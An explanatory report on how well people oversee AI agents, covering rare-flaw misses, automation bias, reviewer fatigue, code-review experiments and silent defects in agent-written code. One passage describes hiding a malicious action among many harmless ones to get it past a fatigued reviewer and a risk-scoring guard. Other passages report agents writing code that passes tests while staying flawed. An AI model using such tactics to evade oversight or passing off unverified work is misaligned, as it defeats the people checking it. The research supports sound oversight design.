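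Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so radiologists see cancers about as rarely as a reviewer would see flawed steps if one in 200 were flawed. If there were ten equally common kinds of flaw, each kind would appear in only 0.05% of steps. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest objects may also have been harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

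### A day with one flawed step

Suppose a reviewer gets 200 requests a day and, on average, one is flawed. If the flaws are independent, about 37% of days have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have more. Reading every request at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes a day, while clicking "approve" without reading, at 3 seconds each, takes 10.

| Per day, on average | Reads every request | Approves everything |
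|---|---|---|
| Time | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Flaws missed | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sound steps rejected | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 2.1 | 1 |

The table assumes that the careful reader catches 90% of flaws and wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps. Under these assumptions, a reviewer who approves every step without reading makes fewer wrong decisions than the careful reader and saves an hour and a half. Each approval also brings an immediate reward, because the agent can continue. The damage from the one bad step may appear months later, as with the forgotten tax program in the database plan, and somebody else may have to repair it.

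The careful reader spends about 100 extra minutes for each flaw caught, plus the time lost to false alarms. That time is well spent if the flaw would have wiped the customer records, but not if it would only have misnamed a file. A company can therefore have good reason to want careful reading even though the reviewer has little incentive to do it.

Rarity also gives an attentive reviewer a reason to need more evidence. Suppose a certain oddity is ten times as common in flawed steps as in sound ones. If p is the share of steps that are flawed, the chance that an odd-looking step is flawed is:

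P(flawed, given the oddity) = 10p / (10p + 1 − p)

When half of the steps are flawed, a step with the oddity has a 91% chance of being flawed. When one in 200 is flawed, the chance is 4.8%, so about 19 of every 20 objections to the oddity would be false alarms. Objecting is still right if a miss does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easily true when the step would wipe a server. But a reviewer who has just raised several false alarms may not feel that the next oddity is worth objecting to.

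### Deference to a reliable machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In one of the first experiments on it, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and signaled when to act. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right.

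When the aid failed to report an event, the students who relied on it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid made a recommendation that contradicted the instruments, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

Students with an aid may have missed events partly because they rarely had to find one on their own. That rarity doesn't explain why they followed the aid's bad recommendations, since the aid had drawn their attention to the decision and the contrary evidence was in front of them. A reviewer can therefore be alert, read the whole command and still approve it because the agent has been right so often. If the agent is right more often than the reviewer on some kind of step, deferring to it gives better results on average, but the review then adds nothing.

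An approval request encourages reviewers to defer to the agent because they see its answer first. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. For the database plan, the reviewer could list everything a safe move requires before opening the plan. Comparing the plan with that list would also help them notice a missing step, but this approach takes far more effort than reading twenty lines.

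### Attention as a limited supply

If every request uses up some attention, asking a person to check more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for coding agents. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the others go to a person, which Turan calls escalation. The reviewer's reliability on request number ℓ is:

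r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward.

A dangerous action gets through if the guard lets it run or if the reviewer wrongly approves it:

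Share of danger that gets through = [dangerous actions run automatically + Σ (1 − r(ℓ))] / all dangerous actions

The sum runs over the dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. A high threshold increases the first term, while a low one sends the reviewer more requests and increases the second. Turan calculated the result for a set of 125 actions and three capacities.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
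|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A smaller example shows why escalating fewer actions can be safer. Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25, and one of 100 actions is dangerous. If all 100 go to the reviewer in random order, the formula gives an average reliability of 56%. If the guard sends only 20, the reviewer is still perfectly reliable, so sending 20 is safer as long as the dangerous action has more than a 56% chance of being among them.

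This result depends on both the reviewer's fatigue and the guard's ability to recognise some of the safe actions and keep them from using up the reviewer's attention. If the guard chose which actions to escalate at random, escalating everything would be best, because the reviewer would still have at least a 20% chance of catching any danger in each additional request.

Turan simulated the fatigue, choosing the shape of the curve rather than fitting it to data from people. Turan did measure how a guard built from fixed rules and an AI model scored the 125 actions. One person had labelled the actions, and 83 counted as dangerous. Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that the labels are debatable, but it doesn't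 show how much human reviewers would disagree.

Two thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous, so the best escalation rates of 64% to 72% are a poor guide to work in which one step in 200 is flawed. A useful guard could probably escalate far fewer actions there. The reviewer in the model also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's participants did after a break. If rest restored the reviewer's capacity, a company could safely send more actions to a person over a whole day. But a fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake, which is much too optimistic.

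An attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with the reviewer's capacity set at 25, a cautious guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% prevented the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. Its protection then declined too, and by about 250 the attack succeeded around 80% of the time, which was also its highest success rate against the cautious guard.

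### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with a slower loss of skill, which a break would not repair. Their argument builds on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine takes over most of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. An administrator who once moved databases by hand might notice that a numeric field will drop leading zeros, but might miss it after three years of approving an agent's plans. A newcomer might never learn that this can happen.

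Mitchell and colleagues support this with research linking extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a loss of skill. They also cite developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but much of it concerns using AI in general rather than supervising agents, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. A direct test would track over months whether people who only review catch fewer planted flaws than colleagues who still do part of the work themselves.

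Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is running. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The tools do differ, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, and studies of first-time users provide little evidence about what reviewers learn with experience.

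Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that reviewers have to assess explanations with the same weakened judgement, and that explanations can be wrong and may increase misplaced trust. A better display also cannot make reviewers less tired or give them knowledge they lack. In the Microsoft studies, highlighting the evidence for an agent's answer did not raise the share of errors that reviewers caught, which supports this caution.

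The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align AI systems better with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations require oversight now, and that some failures are unavoidable in flexible systems. They also warn again about training agents on careless approvals. Their reply is a strong argument against using approvals as the only training signal, but it is less convincing for a future agent whose errors are so rare that human reviewers catch almost none of them, which research on rare targets suggests may happen.

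### Planted flaws

Airports in many countries add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tell screeners immediately when they spot one. Airports do this mainly to train and monitor screeners, but planted items can also make people search better.

Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the real ones and, after the students answered, showed them where it was. In another, the students did 50 extra displays, half with a T, in a single block halfway through. Both methods significantly increased the share of Ts that the students found in the real displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also took longer to decide that a display had no T, 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

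Further experiments suggest that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common, and feedback alone does not explain the benefit. The benefit also depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, which is a serious limitation when reviewing agents' plans. A company can plant commands that delete a folder because it already knows about that danger, but practice with those probably won't help reviewers remember the tax program that is missing from the plan.

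Students with the scattered Ts found a target in 25% of all displays. If a day's review had 200 steps and one real flaw, a company would have to plant about 65 more flawed steps to reach that rate, or about 21 to reach 10%. The planted steps also have to be harmless if somebody approves them. Anthropic achieved this by changing only the displayed text.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. In Wolfe's experiment, the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each image. Even if planted flaws don't improve attention, a company can use them to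 measure reviewers' catch rate.

### Pauses, breaks and rotation

A pause before each answer doesn't have the same effect as a break from the work. Wolfe and colleagues found that making people wait before they could respond did not eliminate the rare-target effect. Forcing reviewers to wait five seconds before they can click "approve" may prevent some slips, but it doesn't make them read the step.

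Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed too. Showing searchers which parts of a picture they had not looked at did not help, according to Becker and colleagues. Splitting each display in two and showing half of the items at a time did not help either. This second result is relevant to step-by-step review because it suggests that smaller pieces don't by themselves stop people from missing rare problems. But letters on a screen are much simpler than steps in a plan, and a smaller step may still be easier to understand.

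Breaks address the decline over time, and the evidence for them is better. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the usual decline. Rotation should help for the same reason if the other task is different enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between work with and without AI, which would also maintain their skills, but they don't cite a test of rotation among people who review agents. Neither breaks nor rotation change how rare the flaws are, so a rested reviewer may still miss many of them.

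Changing the question can work better than making people answer more slowly. In an experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the rare-target effect, but it came back when researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target. Reviewers could similarly be required to name the riskiest step in a plan before approving it. That would at least make them look at every step, though they might still decide that the riskiest one is fine.

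### Second readers

If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. But two tired reviewers who both expect sound steps are likely to miss some of the same flaws, so the real improvement should be smaller. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it did not.

A second reader who sees only the steps that the first reader approved is even more likely to miss flaws, because fewer of those steps are flawed. If one step in 200 is flawed, and the first reader catches 70% of the flaws and passes everything else on, only about one in 660 of the steps that reach the second reader is flawed. A second reader who knows that a colleague has approved each step also has another reason to defer. It would make more sense to hide the first verdict and give the second reader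 a smaller set of steps in which flaws are more common, such as those that the first reader or an automatic check found doubtful.

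## Splitting a code change into parts: experiments on code review

Software teams routinely use code review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's change before it takes effect and either approves it or comments on what is wrong. The programmer usually submits the change as a pull request, which lists the altered files with the old and new versions side by side. About 70% of developers spend two to eight hours a week reviewing code, according to a talk by Bacchelli (2022).

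A pull request often has more than one purpose. For example, a developer adding a feature may also clean up some untidy code nearby. Programmers call such a change tangled. The reviewer has to work out which lines belong together, much as the reviewer of the database plan has to work out which steps serve the backup and which serve the copy. Splitting a tangled change into one pull request per purpose is a form of decomposition, and researchers have tested whether it helps reviewers find defects.

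Reviewing code differs from reviewing a plan because a team can run code before accepting it, while most plans can't be run without taking the actions the reviewer is supposed to approve. In one small experiment, Zietsman (2026) had an AI model review five functions, each with a planted bug, and also ran tests written in advance. One function estimated interest rates between two dates along a straight line, although bond markets use a different curve. Five reviews by the model all passed this function as correct, but the prepared test exposed the bug. The comparison was unfair because whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. Still, running code can settle a question that reading can't, provided somebody has written down the right answer.

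### One pull request or two

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested how splitting a code change into parts affects its review. The 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They reviewed a change to JPacman, a version of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines of code. Before the review, they added three small features to the program to get to know it.

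The change covered about 100 lines in seven files and had two purposes. It gave one of the game's enemies a new way of choosing its moves, and it moved some code that all the enemies used into one place. The researchers planted three defects that made the program behave wrongly. Half of the participants received the change as one pull request, and the other half received the same lines as two, one for each purpose.

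| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 | |
| Planted defects found (of 42) | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not raise the catch rate. The group with two pull requests found three fewer defects, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval for the effect of splitting, based on how much individual results varied, runs from a catch rate 26 percentage points lower to one 12 points higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for this kind of change, though a modest one is possible.

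The effect on false alarms looks better. The reported averages and spread imply that six of the 14 people with the mixed pull request raised one false alarm each, compared with one of 14 in the other group. In one false alarm, a reviewer complained that a variable was never used, although it controlled how often a loop ran, as noted in a code comment.

This result is less certain than its p-value makes it seem. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the same numbers. Di Biase and colleagues also tested several outcomes and chose not to adjust for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

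They offer an explanation based on screen recordings. People with separate pull requests more often opened related files to see how the rest of the program used the changed code. A reviewer who does this is less likely to object to something that turns out to be fine. But three of the six false alarms in the mixed group came from people who had also looked at related code, so this can't fully explain the difference.

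If the effect is real, splitting by purpose may lower the false-alarm rate for each item enough to offset the extra judgements. The earlier calculation for the database plan assumed a constant rate. The reviewers with two pull requests suggested more improvements than the others did, so they had not simply become reluctant to comment.

Participants who reviewed two pull requests were more likely to say that the change separated its concerns logically, but they did no better on questions about the change's purpose. Di Biase and colleagues still recommend splitting changes by purpose, partly because two pull requests took no longer to review than one. They also cite an earlier study in which students did review tasks better with separated changes. Their recommendation seems sensible for programmers, but it doesn't show that splitting helps people catch defects.

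### Small changes and large ones

Another experiment seems to support small pieces much more strongly. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, mostly professionals, review a small change to a text editor (31 lines) and then two large ones (233 and 490 lines). On average, the developers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

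Some defects are harder to see than others, so the researchers also compared how often reviewers caught a single type, in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers (76%) caught it. The 490-line change contained two such defects, and 32% to 40% of reviewers caught each one.

But nobody in this experiment reviewed a large change that had been split into small ones. A reviewer who receives ten small pull requests instead of one large one still has as many lines to read, and may read the tenth less carefully than the first. Participants spent 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second, and the average number of defects they found fell from 3.7 to 3.0.

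The reviewers also read the small change far more slowly. Dividing the average review time by the number of lines displayed gives about 16 seconds per line for the small change, 7 for the 233-line change and 3 for the 490-line change. Learning the interface probably took up some of the time on the small change, but the gap is wide. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether people missed more in large changes because they had too much to keep in mind or because they made less effort. Review time was the strongest predictor of how many defects a person found, so lower effort is a plausible explanation. If it is the right one, a small piece helps mainly by getting people to slow down, and a reviewer who spent five times as long on the large change might do nearly as well as on the small one.

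This may also be why the JPacman reviewers gained so little. Their mixed change was only about 100 lines long, and splitting it did not change the total.

Baum and colleagues call a defect delocalized if a reader can see it only by combining several parts of the code. The swapped values are an example, because the line that passes them looks fine until the reader compares it with the function's definition. The backup and its key in the database plan are another example.

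To find out what helps people see such defects, the researchers gave 45 of the participants a working memory test, in which they had to remember a series of letters while doing sums. People with better scores tended to find more delocalized defects (the correlation was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For all other defects, the correlation was practically zero (−0.01). The estimate is imprecise because the three changes contained only six delocalized defects, but the contrast makes sense. If an agent shows its plan one step at a time and hides the earlier steps, the reviewer has to rely on memory even more.

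### The last file gets less attention

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and reviewers start with the top file in more than half of reviews, according to research that Bacchelli summarises. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether file order affects which defects reviewers find. They gave 106 people a change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, the two defective files were swapped.

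One defect left customers at membership level 2 without a discount specified in the documentation. The other set the shipping charge to the United Kingdom too high.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

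Only the difference for the discount was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report it as 64% lower odds, which is equivalent to a fall from 61% to 36%. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them said afterwards that position had made no difference to whether they found the defects, so reviewers probably won't correct for its effect on their own.

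The files were only 44 to 63 lines long, so the effect appears even in a short review. It is harder to establish whether the effect leads to more bugs in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked which files later needed a bug fix. The share rose slightly, from 56.7% of files in first position to 61.5% of files in thirtieth. More than half of the files count as defective, so the measure must include many problems that no reviewer could have caught at the time. Also, only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and these may be riskier for other reasons.

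In the same data, files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. A comment count, like an approval rate, is a poor measure of what reviewers caught.

Baum and colleagues tested whether reviewers find defects faster when the parts of a code change are shown in a better order. They put related pieces of code next to each other, tried to give readers information before they needed it, and compared such orders with deliberately poor ones. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but results varied so much between people that the difference could be chance (p = 0.26). The researchers had wanted at least 60 participants but got 50, so whether a better order helps remains uncertain.

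### Telling reviewers what to look for

The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from a change in the instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) showed 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file if something went wrong, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long been able to defeat.

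One group simply reviewed the code. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these groups also received a checklist.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
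| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

All four groups saw the same code, so the flaws were equally visible. Many people in the first group could presumably have recognised them but were checking for something else. One explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security."

More than half of the people who received the instruction still missed the password in the log, some because they didn't know enough about security. The instruction may also lead people to overlook ordinary errors while they look for security flaws, but the experiment couldn't test this because the code contained no other planted defects.

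More surprisingly, the checklists added no significant benefit, even though the short one contained only questions relevant to this code, including ones that pointed towards both flaws. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the simple request had already produced most of the benefit that a checklist might.

A guided checklist is the closest equivalent to reviewing a plan step by step. It leads the reviewer through the code one class and one method at a time, showing only the questions that apply there. Wurzel Gonçalves, who tested one, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that it doesn't make people more efficient at complex reviews because "it limits the individual approach". People reviewed complex changes better with a plain checklist that let them move freely around the code. The differences are tentative because most participants were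 new to code review and found few defects with any method. Still, the guided checklist didn't help these beginners on complex changes, though one would expect beginners to benefit most from guidance.

### When an AI model reviews the code first

An AI model can also give the reviewer a list of suspected problems. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of ChatGPT's code for the people who rated it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how a generated review affects professional developers.

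Their 29 participants had 11 years of programming experience on average and completed 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems. Each participant reviewed one program alone, another starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as automatic, to imitate a perfect tool.

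Participants kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had raised. They reported more minor problems than when they worked alone, but no more serious ones, and they were no faster or more confident. Even the perfect list saved no time, because people still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

The list also changed where reviewers looked. People who worked alone commented on many parts of a program, while those who started from a list mostly stayed with the places it mentioned. Any aid that picks out pieces for a person to check carries the risk that a defect it leaves out will get less attention than it would have had without the aid. The experiment didn't test whether it would help reviewers to note their own concerns before opening the list.

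Only about 14 of the 48 planted problems made a program behave wrongly, and most of the others made the code harder to maintain. The experiment may therefore have had too few serious problems to detect an improvement. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so a list from one of them would include more of the serious problems.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which AI agents reviewed 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 named the bug in one of its five most important comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

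Some of these bugs got past the original human reviewers and were discovered only after the team accepted the change. Opus 5 found 64.2% of these missed bugs, so a current agent can catch many defects that people miss. But the score measures only whether the known bug is among the agent's five comments. The other four may be valuable or false alarms, and a person reading the list still has to decide which. Nobody in the benchmark had to make that decision, so the results can't show whether a person working with an agent avoids the problem that Tufano and colleagues found.

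The agents had trouble with much the same things as people. They were less likely to find a bug when the change was large or mixed different kinds of edits, or when finding the bug required reasoning about distant parts of the code. On 800 further tasks from a company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the project that wasn't in the change. Agents also sometimes treated a misleading pull request description as accurate.

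Using several models doesn't necessarily supply the missing knowledge. In another of Zietsman's tests, four AI reviewers examined a function that broke a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Each reviewed it five times, and none found the error.

### From code to plans

This research supports dividing the review of the database plan by subgoal rather than by step. A subgoal such as "a complete copy of the records" has one purpose, like a well-made pull request, and the reviewer can check whether its steps achieve it. Judging by the evidence from JPacman, this would probably lead to fewer mistaken objections. The reviewer should also be able to see the whole plan at any time, since some flaws span two subgoals.

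Position matters for this plan because its most dangerous steps, 19 and 20, come last. A review tool could show them first without changing the order in which the agent runs them. But the reviewer would then read about wiping the old machine before reading about the backup that is supposed to make this safe. Keeping the order and asking the reviewer to return to the irreversible steps at the end may work better.

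The easiest idea to borrow is asking reviewers a specific question. The tool could ask "Which steps could lose data or expose it?" instead of "Do you approve this plan?" The security experiment suggests this could help a lot when reviewers have the relevant knowledge but are thinking about something else. It probably won't help people who lack the knowledge.

The catch rates apply less well to plans. A code reviewer reads the instructions that the computer will follow, so an error such as two swapped values is visible in the code. A plan step such as "Copy the customers table" only describes the action, and the lost zeros may not appear until the agent writes the command. The share of people who catch an error in a short plan may therefore be lower than the 76% who caught the swapped values in a short piece of code.

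A software team can also run tests and often withdraw a faulty change later. The nearest equivalent for the database plan is a rehearsal on a copy, with email switched off. This would reveal the lost zeros and show whether the backup restores correctly. It would miss the orders that customers place during the real move, unless somebody thought to simulate them. It would also miss the tax program, for the same reason the plan does.

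## Silent defects in code written by an agent

A programmer working with a coding agent often has to decide alone whether the work is good enough, just after the tests have passed. A silent defect is an error that passes the visible checks and gives no warning. Agents produce such defects without anybody planting them. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had agents write or repair security-sensitive code and confirmed 170 silent security flaws in 1,030 runs. One agent, which was supposed to stop outsiders from slipping commands into a program, limited the length of the input but left the dangerous part in place. The code passed because the tests used only harmless input. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, so the rate may be quite different today.

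*Looks Fine to Me* followed how people review such code, from the first check to the repair.

### Six short tasks

Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used a coding agent to write six small functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had an obvious error in the other two. Each obvious error made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem.

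Participants could submit their code only after it passed the automatic check. They couldn't see what the check tested, but the instructions warned that it covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 |
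| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Show the current status of each machine | Keeps the first report instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Add up a member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

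Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a result, or 39%. The fix rate ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Where the reviews failed

The researchers coded what participants typed and tested, and combined this with the logs to see how far each review got.

| Stage reached | Cases | Missed defects that got no further than the stage before |
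|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 | 6 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly.

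Very few people skipped checking. More than half of the 43 misses came from people who checked only in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. When people tested something relevant, they produced evidence of the defect in 35 of 40 cases, so the main difficulty was working out what to test. In terms of the four links between a flaw and a catch, the defect was visible and people examined the code, but many never examined the relevant part.

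The exact counts are debatable. A second researcher coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. The researchers may also have missed some checks, because reading code carefully without typing leaves little trace in the logs.

Generic checks seem to be common outside the laboratory too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified about 500 accounts of how scientists check code from an AI tool. In 53% of them, the scientist ran the code to see whether it worked without errors. Only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with a known result, and 3% mentioned a set of tests.

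Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the agent to write the tests as well. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check them too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, the agents' own tests passed at the end of 74% of stages, but only 53% of those stages also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Across all stages, 50% passed the hidden tests, so a pass on the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the code was right.

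### A test that reveals the fault

In the billing task, the agent had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. Its code ignored the refunds too. The amounts below are invented.

| Input | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 |
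| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The first test only confirms that the code runs and can handle an ordinary charge. The second is better thought out, because cancellations could go wrong, but this code handles them correctly. Only the refund exposes the defect, and the reviewer still has to know that the total should be zero. In five of the 71 cases across all the tasks, people saw output that exposed the defect and didn't realise what it meant.

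Refunds are a fairly obvious thing to test, since the task is about them. The timetable defect was much harder to find, and only one participant in 12 fixed it. If one class runs from 9 to 10, the code correctly merges it with a class that runs from 9:30 to 11 and keeps it separate from one that starts at 10:15. The error appears only if the second class starts at exactly 10.

### Confidence, time and skill

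Participants rated their confidence that their code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. A reviewer's confidence would therefore help little in deciding which approvals need a second look.

The two groups differed much more in how long they spent. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair the code and test it again, so these averages don't show that the others would have fixed the defect with five more minutes.

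People's ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat related to whether they fixed a defect. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. They gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

The amount of activity was a poor guide to who would fix a defect. People who fixed one spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who did not. The successful group may have been reading or thinking during that time. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate who would succeed either.

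In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in a code completion tool, such as counting down where the program should count up. Among 55 students, those who ran their code more often tended to accept more of the wrong suggestions. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with a single keystroke also tended to accept a larger share of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73). Some of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept the errors too.

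In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants with more Python skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The size of the effect is uncertain because participants rated their own skill and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is plausible because someone can know how to delegate a task without knowing which input will break a function.

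Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). About 92% checked something beyond the required test in each half, but in the second half they were more likely to recognise the defect. Their confidence hardly changed. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may account for some or all of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions, which programmers would have less reason to suspect in their ordinary work.

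### After a visible failure

A failed test shows the programmer that something is wrong and often where to look. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) replaced working AI code with slightly faulty versions and showed programming students the test that failed. The students were more likely to edit this code directly, and to succeed at their next attempt, than when the AI had got the task wrong by itself.

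A visible failure might also make people more careful with whatever the agent does next. In interviews before the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, one of 12 regular AI users said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

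The 11 cases come from just six people, so they are weak evidence that a single success is enough to undo the warning. If those people had fixed one more defect, a simple comparison of the counts would no longer have been statistically significant. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the difference in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The safest reading is that a failure may sharpen attention briefly, but the effect can't be relied on to last.

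### Judging a single line

Reviewing assertions instead of the much longer code could lighten people's work. An assertion is a line that states a condition the program must meet, and the program stops with an error if the condition is false. An AI model can write assertions that capture what the code is meant to do.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. They showed 86 people short functions, each with a description and an assertion. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

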